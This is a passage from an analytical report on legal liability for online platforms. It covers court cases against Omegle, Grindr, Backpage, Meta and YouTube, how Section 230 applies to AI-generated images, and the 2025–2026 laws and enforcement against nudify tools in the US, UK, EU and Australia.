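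A.M. also brought a trafficking claim, which was harder to make. She had to allege that Omegle itself knowingly recruited users, and that it knew or recklessly ignored that some were children who would be drawn into commercial sex acts. Mosman dismissed her first version of the claim but accepted a revised one in a later District of Oregon opinion, *A.M. v. Omegle.com LLC*. He relied partly on Omegle's own warning that "Predators have been known to use Omegle", which suggested that the company knew about the danger. To meet the commercial requirement, A.M. alleged that advertisers paid Omegle because of the sexual activity on the site.

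Mosman compared Omegle to a free hotel that puts random guests in shared rooms, doesn't check ages, makes its money from strip club advertisements and is repeatedly told about child abuse on the premises. He wrote that a victim could sue such a hotel, so A.M. could sue a website that worked the same way. Jurecic and Pompilio considered this a very broad definition of trafficking, since no abuser had paid for access to a child. They thought that having to prove knowledge or recklessness would protect more responsible sites.

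The two sides settled, and the case ended on 2 November 2023. Omegle closed six days later. A.M.'s lawyers, C.A. Goldberg, PLLC, say in *CA Goldberg PLLC requires Omegle.com to shut down forever* that the closure was a term of the settlement. In a farewell message, the founder, Leif K-Brooks, wrote that the site was "no longer sustainable, financially nor psychologically". He later added thanks to A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle".

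To separate adults from children, Omegle would have had to check ages, which would have ended the anonymity that attracted many people to the site. K-Brooks had told the court at one point that he was the only employee. For such a business, closing may have been cheaper than a redesign. A.M. may have got more from the settlement than she could have won at trial, since a jury would normally award money and leave the site running.

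Another family sued Omegle over the abuse of their child and lost. A federal appeals court in the south-east ruled that they had not plausibly alleged that the company actually knew about the trafficking, according to ABA Journal's *Tween's parents can't sue video chat service for child porn*. Mosman had compared the same site to a negligent hotel, so the result of a trafficking claim can depend heavily on the court and on how the lawyers write the complaint.

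### Why Matthew Herrick lost

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app that matches people by interests and location. He posed as Herrick and sent other users to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick argued that Grindr was defective because it had no features to stop impersonation.

The Second Circuit rejected the claim in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). The judges saw it as an attempt to hold Grindr responsible for another person's posts, because the missing features mattered only in making it harder for the former boyfriend to post fake profiles or easier for Grindr to remove them. Herrick also said Grindr should have warned him, but he had closed his account more than a year before the harassment began, so a warning when he joined would not have prevented it.

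The order has no force as precedent. Herrick appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019) without deciding whether the lower court was right.

| Case | What the plaintiff blamed | Did the claim depend on users' posts? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lemmon v. Snap | A speed filter combined with unexplained rewards | No, the danger was the speeding | Parents could continue, with causation undecided |
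| A.M. v. Omegle | Pairing children with adults | No, because the pairing came first | Settlement and closure |
| Herrick v. Grindr | No features to stop fake profiles | Yes, the harm came from the fake profiles and messages | Dismissed |

These cases are more alike than the table suggests. Grindr's matching also brought strangers together, and Herrick described a danger that a designer could have foreseen. When Carrie Goldberg, one of Herrick's lawyers, later represented A.M., she had the Snap ruling as a precedent, and her new client's claim did not begin with a fake profile.

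### Backpage before and after 2018

Backpage hosted classified ads, many of them for commercial sex. It became the market leader after Craigslist, a larger classifieds site, removed its "adult" section in September 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), an audit by the US government's spending watchdog, describes buyers and sellers moving from Craigslist to Backpage, which suggests that Craigslist's decision mostly displaced the trade.

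Visa and Mastercard stopped handling Backpage's payments in July 2015, after Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County in Illinois, wrote to them. A federal appeals court later found that Dart had violated the site's right to free speech by pressuring the companies. Research that the GAO cites found that Backpage had to work hard to keep taking card payments, but the site survived for almost three years after the companies withdrew.

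In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage from a lawsuit by its victims over how the site was built. The court held that the site's lack of safety features reflected choices about what to publish. The judges in Herrick's case relied on that decision.

Congress responded with FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act. FOSTA made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for aggravated cases. It also removed Section 230 immunity from some lawsuits by trafficking victims and some state prosecutions. This change allowed A.M. to bring her trafficking claim against Omegle.

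Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. They didn't need the new law, because Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal charges. The GAO concluded that the two events were too close together to separate their effects.

After April 2018, many operators moved their sites abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers spread across many services, and no single site replaced Backpage nationally. Some turned to boards where buyers review sex workers, and others to "sugar dating" sites, which introduce people for paid relationships. The number of advertisements would be a poor measure of how much of the trade survived, because spam and scams increased on the remaining advertising sites. One software company suggested that the new operators couldn't attract or afford staff able to screen advertisements as Backpage had.

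The police also lost a source of evidence. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, but getting records from a foreign site can take months or years. In a 2019 document, the FBI reported that its ability to find trafficking victims and offenders had fallen significantly since the seizure.

The GAO found that prosecutors brought at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who ran such sites, mostly under older racketeering and money-laundering laws. By March 2021, they had brought only one case under FOSTA's aggravated offence. One person had sued for damages under the same part of the law, and a court had dismissed the case. Officials said prosecutors had rarely used FOSTA because it was new and could not apply to earlier conduct, and because the older laws worked well.

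Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that FOSTA put sex workers in more danger. Many lost the websites they had used to advertise and communicate, and some had to work on the street. FOSTA was probably not the only cause, because the seizure of Backpage alone would have deprived many people of their main place to advertise. But the seizure doesn't explain why other sites also removed material.

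### Why sites that were not targets changed

Under FOSTA a company could be liable for "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking, but Congress did not explain what that meant for a website. Jurecic and Pompilio describe two safe responses: a company could stop moderating, so that it never learned of anything illegal, or it could remove everything that looked risky. Craigslist closed its American personal advertisements in March 2018, before the bill became law. Another company stopped providing technical services to a social network run by sex workers.

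The earlier decision rule helps explain this. Suppose a general classifieds site earns $100,000 a year from personal advertisements. If a vague law creates a 4% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $5 million to defend, the expected cost is $200,000, so the site should close the section even if it is certain to win in court. A site that earns $50 million a year from advertisements for sex would keep running them at the same risk. Broad liability can therefore drive out cautious companies first and leave the business to companies that depend on it.

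A claim like the one against Snap creates less of this problem, because it concerns one feature that a company can identify and change. Removing a speed filter doesn't require the company to guess which of its users' messages might be illegal.

Courts later narrowed FOSTA. In 2022 the appeals court that had decided the Snap case ruled that victims of child sexual abuse material could not sue Reddit merely for ignoring illegal posts. They had to show that the company's own conduct broke the trafficking law. In 2023 another appeals court held that parts of FOSTA apply only to someone who intends to aid the crime. These rulings gave careful companies more protection, but came four or five years after many sites had changed their rules.

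### The social media trials of 2026

Lawyers for young people have since applied the design argument to features that almost every large social network uses, such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the bottom of a page. They blame these features for compulsive use. In the first of these cases to reach trial in Los Angeles, a woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood sued Meta and YouTube over her depression and anxiety.

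On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta therefore owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. The plaintiff had also argued that the companies failed to warn users about the risks, Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported.

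In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

These features are harder to separate from users' posts than a speed filter is. Infinite scroll would not keep a child awake without interesting posts to scroll through. But a company can turn off autoplay without deleting any videos, and similar reasoning let the case against Snap proceed. If the appeals judges take up Section 230, their ruling will matter far more to the companies than the $6 million, because one jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

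The Los Angeles cases have not yet produced a second verdict. In July a Florida teenager dropped a case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026). Meta then settled with two more teenagers just before or during jury selection in October (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Snap settled with the same two on 2 November, which ended that trial as well (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

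A single $6 million verdict is small for the companies, but thousands of similar cases are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, the companies would owe $12 billion. Settling with a few teenagers avoids verdicts that could raise the cost of settling the rest, and it keeps more evidence from coming out at trial.

In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal puts the total at up to $18 billion, counting settlements with nearly every state and territory. Even the lower figure is about 4,000 times Meta's share of the Los Angeles verdict. A state's lawsuit can also be a stronger deterrent than an individual's because the state can demand changes for every young user.

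Some states avoid the design question by suing over what a company told the public. Section 230 is a weak defence against this kind of claim, because the company made the statements itself. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. Virginia and Oregon are using a similar approach against xAI. But Herrick's claim that Grindr had deceived people failed, because Grindr's terms of service stated that it took no responsibility for monitoring what users posted.

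### Text and images that a model makes

Section 230 protects a company only from claims over other people's information. This third condition for immunity is in doubt when a chatbot writes a message or an image tool creates a fake nude. The law defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a user and an AI company could both be providers of the same picture.

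The case against immunity is strong for undressing tools. The Second Circuit said in Herrick's case that a service can lose protection if it "assisted in the development of what made the content unlawful". Grindr did not write any of the fake profiles in that case. With an undressing tool, the user supplies a lawful holiday photo of a woman and an instruction, but the model generates the fake naked body that makes the picture abusive.

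An AI company can reply that its model is a neutral tool, like a photo editor, and that the user decided what to make. This comparison works best when the user does most of the creative work, for example by telling a chatbot to correct the spelling in a message they wrote, and works poorly when a few words produce a detailed image the user could not have drawn. The company might add that a model learns from text and pictures other people created. This argument is even weaker, since a human writer who has learned from other people's books is still responsible for the new sentences they write.

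Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. At a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text would fall outside Section 230. Neither view binds a court, but both fit the definition in the law.

A company is more likely to be immune when it only passes on someone else's work. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is close to a search engine, but one that adds a false accusation to its summary has produced something new. A site such as Civitai could argue that the models uploaded to it are its users' information, but that argument would be harder to make about pictures from its own image generator. Companies that run models could therefore face more legal risk than those that only host them.

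This question also affects design claims about image tools. Snap could remove its filter without touching users' posts, but a company that stops its model from undressing people changes the pictures the model produces. If those pictures count as the user's information, the company can argue, as Grindr did, that the claim is really about content. That argument fails if the pictures count partly as the company's own information. The outcome of the suits over Grok's pictures may depend on this.

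Even without immunity, an AI company would be liable only if the plaintiff proved a legal duty, a defect and a link to the harm. The company could also claim free-speech protection, as Character.AI did in Megan Garcia's case. An altered photo makes the link to the harm easier to prove than it was for the families who sued Snap, because the woman in a fake nude may be able to point to the exact picture the model made, while the families had to show why a driver sped.

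## Laws against nudify tools in the US, UK, EU and Australia

A woman who sues over a fake nude has to find out which tool made it and persuade a court that the company behind the tool is liable. A legislature can instead make the conduct illegal and leave enforcement to the police or a regulator. Laws on synthetic NCII cover sharing an image, making one, supplying a tool that makes them, and offering a general-purpose tool without adequate safeguards.

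In 2023 the UK Parliament made it a crime to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains that making a fake without sharing it was not an offence, because lawmakers thought the harm came from publication. *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, Part 7 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*, so it came too late for the wave of AI-undressed images on X.

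Bans on making or sharing nudified images apply to users. They may deter some of a nudify site's customers, but the company faces no new penalty. If a tenth of its customers left, it would lose about a tenth of its sales and could keep serving the rest. Under a ban on supplying the tool or a duty to build safeguards, the company can be penalised for its own decisions. Under the earlier decision rule, only these two kinds of law directly increase the company's expected losses.

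| Law | Conduct it covers | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Take It Down Act | Sharing | May 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms' failure to remove reported images | May 2026 |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Supplying the tool | August 2026, blocked in October |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing | January 2024 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Making | February 2026 |
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Supplying the tool, with a defence for good safeguards | June 2026 |
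| EU AI Act ban | Supplying the tool, or offering one without adequate safeguards | December 2026 |
| Australia's age-restricted material codes | Failing to keep children out | March 2026 |

### The Take It Down Act

The federal crime of publishing NCII covers AI-made images as well as real ones. Websites and apps had a year after the Act became law to set up a way for people to report such images. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that this duty applies to "covered platforms", meaning services that provide a forum for user content. After a valid request, a platform must remove the image and any duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

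The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. National Law Review reports that the FTC had sent major platforms a reminder eight days earlier. The FTC (2026) describes a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore a request or offer no way to make one.

The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. It told them they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removal of images on their platforms. According to the FTC's template for the letters, this is not a formal finding. The agency does not appear to have taken any of the 12 to court.

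The complaint in these letters is about a missing request form, which shows how little the Act can do about the tools. A company could avoid the Act's penalties by adding the form and promptly removing the images people report, and still sell fake nudes. A site that sends each picture privately to the customer could also argue that it provides no forum and so is not a covered platform. The penalties are large for such businesses. If the 85 sites in Indicator's 2025 study shared $36 million equally, each would earn about $424,000 a year, which is roughly the penalty for eight violations.

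Ding and Suresh point out that removal laws also put the work of getting images removed on victims. Some don't want to report the abuse, and others lack the money or emotional strength for a long removal process. The tools can also keep producing new images for victims to report.

The Act could also lead platforms to remove lawful images, because they risk a penalty for leaving up an image they should have removed but face no matching penalty under the Act for removing a lawful one. With 48 hours to decide, a moderator who can't tell whether someone consented has good reason to delete the picture. A person could exploit this to get lawful pornography or an embarrassing news photo taken down. The FTC recommends hashing, which gives each removed image a digital fingerprint so that a platform can recognise copies. This spares victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly, but if a platform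 removes a lawful image by mistake, every copy it recognises will be removed too.

Supporters can reply that an intimate image does most of its damage in its first days online, so a slow, careful process would fail many victims. A wrongly removed picture can also be restored, while people can't be made to forget a fake they have seen. That is a good argument for removing images quickly, but it is also a reason to let uploaders appeal afterwards.

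No published study has yet measured whether the removal duty has reduced the number of fakes online. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study of deepfake forums covers 2025, before the duty existed.

### Minnesota's ban

The federal Act leaves similar state removal laws in place, and Minnesota has gone further by targeting the tools. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the state can fine technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, which tracks xAI's lawsuit challenging the law.

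One violation in Minnesota would cost more than the average nudify site earns in a year. The penalty is also large enough to matter to xAI. Four violations a month would cost $2 million, while the subscribers Grok gained from its undressing feature were worth up to $1.8 million a month, according to the rough figures given earlier.

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much lawful expression along with the abuse. A content-based law usually survives a First Amendment challenge only if it serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than it must. Minnesota says its law is narrowly tailored to curb nonconsensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

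A district judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026).

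Neither the refusal nor the temporary block settles whether a state can ban these tools. The block came only two months after the law took effect, so there is no useful evidence of how the ban affected the trade. If Minnesota's law survives the final ruling, other states could copy it.

### Prison for suppliers in the UK

Since 29 June 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence could cover a website, a Telegram bot or an add-on model like those on Civitai. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

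Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier offered the thing for that use. They do not have to prove what the supplier intended. A supplier can avoid conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from making images without consent. This defence gives companies a reason to build safeguards and keep records of how they tested them.

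Under the Act, if a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too. Connivance roughly means knowing about the offence and letting it happen. Another part of the Act makes a company liable for any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. This rule previously covered only listed economic crimes, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an article by the law firm CMS.

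The threat of prison may deter managers whom a fine would not, because a company can treat a fine as a business expense, but a manager has to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat is much weaker for someone who never visits the UK. The offence covers what British nationals and British companies do abroad, but many of the operators ISD identified are registered outside the UK.

Hosting companies are easier to find. The Act exempts a company that unknowingly stores someone else's nudify tool, but only if the company promptly removes the tool or disables access once it knows. A letter from the police or a charity would now give a host a legal reason to act. A host that ignored the letter would lose the exemption, though prosecutors would still have to prove the offence.

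The Act also requires platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of being notified and prevent people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). MLex also reports that AI chatbots are set to come under the UK's rules on illegal content. This could close the gap that kept Grok's standalone app outside most of Ofcom's investigation.

On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. These measures could reduce how many people see a fake, but they do little about a tool that sends its pictures privately to the person who ordered them.

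It is too early to judge the effect of the supply offence, but ISD recorded a baseline. On 1 April 2026, 163 of the 181 nudify sites it studied appeared to be reachable from the UK, and only two of those checked that users were adults. Repeating the count would show whether sites had left the British market, but not whether people had stopped making fakes.

### The EU ban

The EU's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), companies may not put on the market an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

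The ban applies to a provider, the company that offers the system, if the system's purpose is to make this material, as with a nudify site. It also applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second condition can cover a general image tool even if its maker never advertised it for undressing people.

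The ban also covers deployers, but only if they use a system to make such material. The AI Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons as deployers, so a teenager who uses a nudify tool on a classmate's photo falls under national criminal law, not the ban.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives examples of safeguards in its recitals, which explain the law's aims. Providers can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and finished pictures, limit what users may do, and give people a way to report misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must account for users who try to get around the limits, and correct misuse they observe or others report. Because safeguards are judged against the state of the art, a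 company can hardly call refusals impractical when comparable tools already refuse.

Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, supported what The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes as the "Grok amendment". The ban excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover many of the Grok bikini edits that helped bring it about. The exclusion gives providers a clearer line to follow and protects apps for trying on clothes, but it leaves a popular form of humiliation to other laws.

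The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, it is the lower of the two.

| Invented company | Annual turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small nudify site | €1 million | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Mid-sized image app | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
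| Large AI company | €10 billion | €700 million | €700 million |

The lower limit on fines protects small firms that make honest mistakes, but it also helps small nudify businesses. A site that keeps more than 7% of its turnover as profit could pay the maximum fine every year and still make money. Fines alone are therefore a poor deterrent for the companies that depend most on nudify tools. Orders to take the tool off the market, or criminal penalties where a country has them, would matter more.

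*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national authorities are the main enforcers of the ban. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. Belgium will probably give the job to its telecoms regulator, but its parliament has not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law.

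Most of the leading sites in the test that Bot Mutiny reported were still open in the ban's first days, so the ban had not done what Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the law, called "stopping it at source". It is too early to tell whether enforcement will remove the sites.

### General-purpose and open tools

Makers of ordinary image software can object that these laws punish them for what their users do. No filter catches every disguised request, and a cautious company may block classical nudes, medical pictures or adults editing photos of themselves. FOSTA, a US law against sex trafficking, similarly led some cautious websites to remove lawful material.

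Much of this objection does not apply to the EU law, which requires reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones, and excludes cartoonish pictures, medical uses and images of people who have given explicit consent. The regulation describes the ban as a justified and "closely tailored" limit on free expression. It also describes both the forbidden images and the kinds of safeguards that prevent them, whereas FOSTA never defined what counted as "facilitating" a crime.

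The British law is harsher on this point because the supplier must prove that it took all reasonable steps, and a manager could go to prison. Its protection for ordinary software depends mainly on what a reasonable person would think the product was for. That should be easy to decide for a photo editor used mostly on holiday pictures, but harder if the maker has known for months that people use the editor to create fake nudes of strangers.

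Developers of open models can't monitor or correct what people do with copies on their own computers, so the EU law requires only corrections that are reasonable for the way a developer released the system. It also covers a general-purpose system only if people can make the images without "significant technical modification". A small add-on can enable a model to undress people in images, and it is unclear whether installing one counts as a significant modification. If it does, developers of open models could often avoid responsibility for abusive add-ons that others make.

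### Australia's enforcement against nudify services

Australia has the most useful enforcement record because its online safety regulator, eSafety, has acted against individual services for specific conduct and published some traffic figures. On 8 September 2025, eSafety (2025) announced a formal warning to a UK-based company whose three nudify services had been used to make sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company marketed a "schoolgirl" option, and eSafety said the services together received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. By 27 November, the company had blocked Australian users (Cyber Daily, *UK-based 'nudify' app maker blocks Australian access*, 2025).

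The warning relied on rules against CSAM. In March 2026, new codes began requiring services that offer sexual material to keep children out, which gave eSafety another means of enforcement. In May, eSafety (2026) ordered a provider based in Argentina, which had ignored an earlier approach, to comply within 14 days. If it ignored the order, the provider faced penalties of up to A$49.5 million and possible removal from search results.

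What appears to be the same provider withdrew from Australia in June, along with two associated services. Visitors could still see the landing pages, but the pictures were blurred and there was no way to log in. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) dates the announcement to 26 June. Another service promised to comply within three weeks. According to eSafety, the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had by then either left or taken steps to comply.

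These results weaken the objection that operators abroad can ignore national laws. But leaving Australia probably cost the operator little. The service that withdrew in June had about 50,000 Australian visits a month. Indicator's estimates imply a rough average of 16 cents per visitor, so the service would earn about US$96,000 a year there. Even a 1% chance of the maximum penalty would mean an expected loss of A$495,000. The operator might resist much harder if every country, or its largest market, demanded the same.

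The traffic figures also suggest that some users moved to another service. Australian visits to the Argentina-based service rose sharply over about six months, to nearly 40,000 a month in March 2026, and the UK-based provider withdrew during roughly the same period. If all of those visits came from the UK-based provider's former users, they would replace about 40% of the 100,000 visits it lost. Some of the rise may predate the withdrawal or have other causes, and other services may also have gained users. Without a count of visits to all nudify services, it isn't possible to say how much total use fell.

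The three services that withdrew from Australia in 2025 came back under a new owner with age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. An adult who passes the check can presumably still upload a photo of a colleague. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said such services have "absolutely no positive use case", but the codes she was enforcing are meant to keep children out. Age checks may still deter some adults, because proving their age would make them easier to trace.

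Inman Grant expected the first withdrawal to have a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren targeted by other pupils. This is plausible if many pupils are casual users. But eSafety has not published figures showing fewer cases in schools, so there is evidence that the withdrawals reduced access, but not yet that they reduced harm.

eSafety has also put pressure on companies that help people find or build these tools. After it raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require account holders to reduce the risk that people will use their models to make CSAM. Hugging Face must enforce those terms when it learns of a violation or risk action from eSafety. The regulator is also examining whether app stores and search engines are meeting their duties over nudify services.

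Australia's parliament has since passed a wider law, the Digital Duty of Care legislation, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), published on 25 November. The government's bill required online services to take active steps against serious harm and proposed penalties of up to A$109.2 million, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability* (McConvey, 2026) describes a planned power to send removal notices specifically to nudify websites and apps. These notices could target the tools themselves, which age checks leave available to adults, but the law is too new to know how well the notices work.
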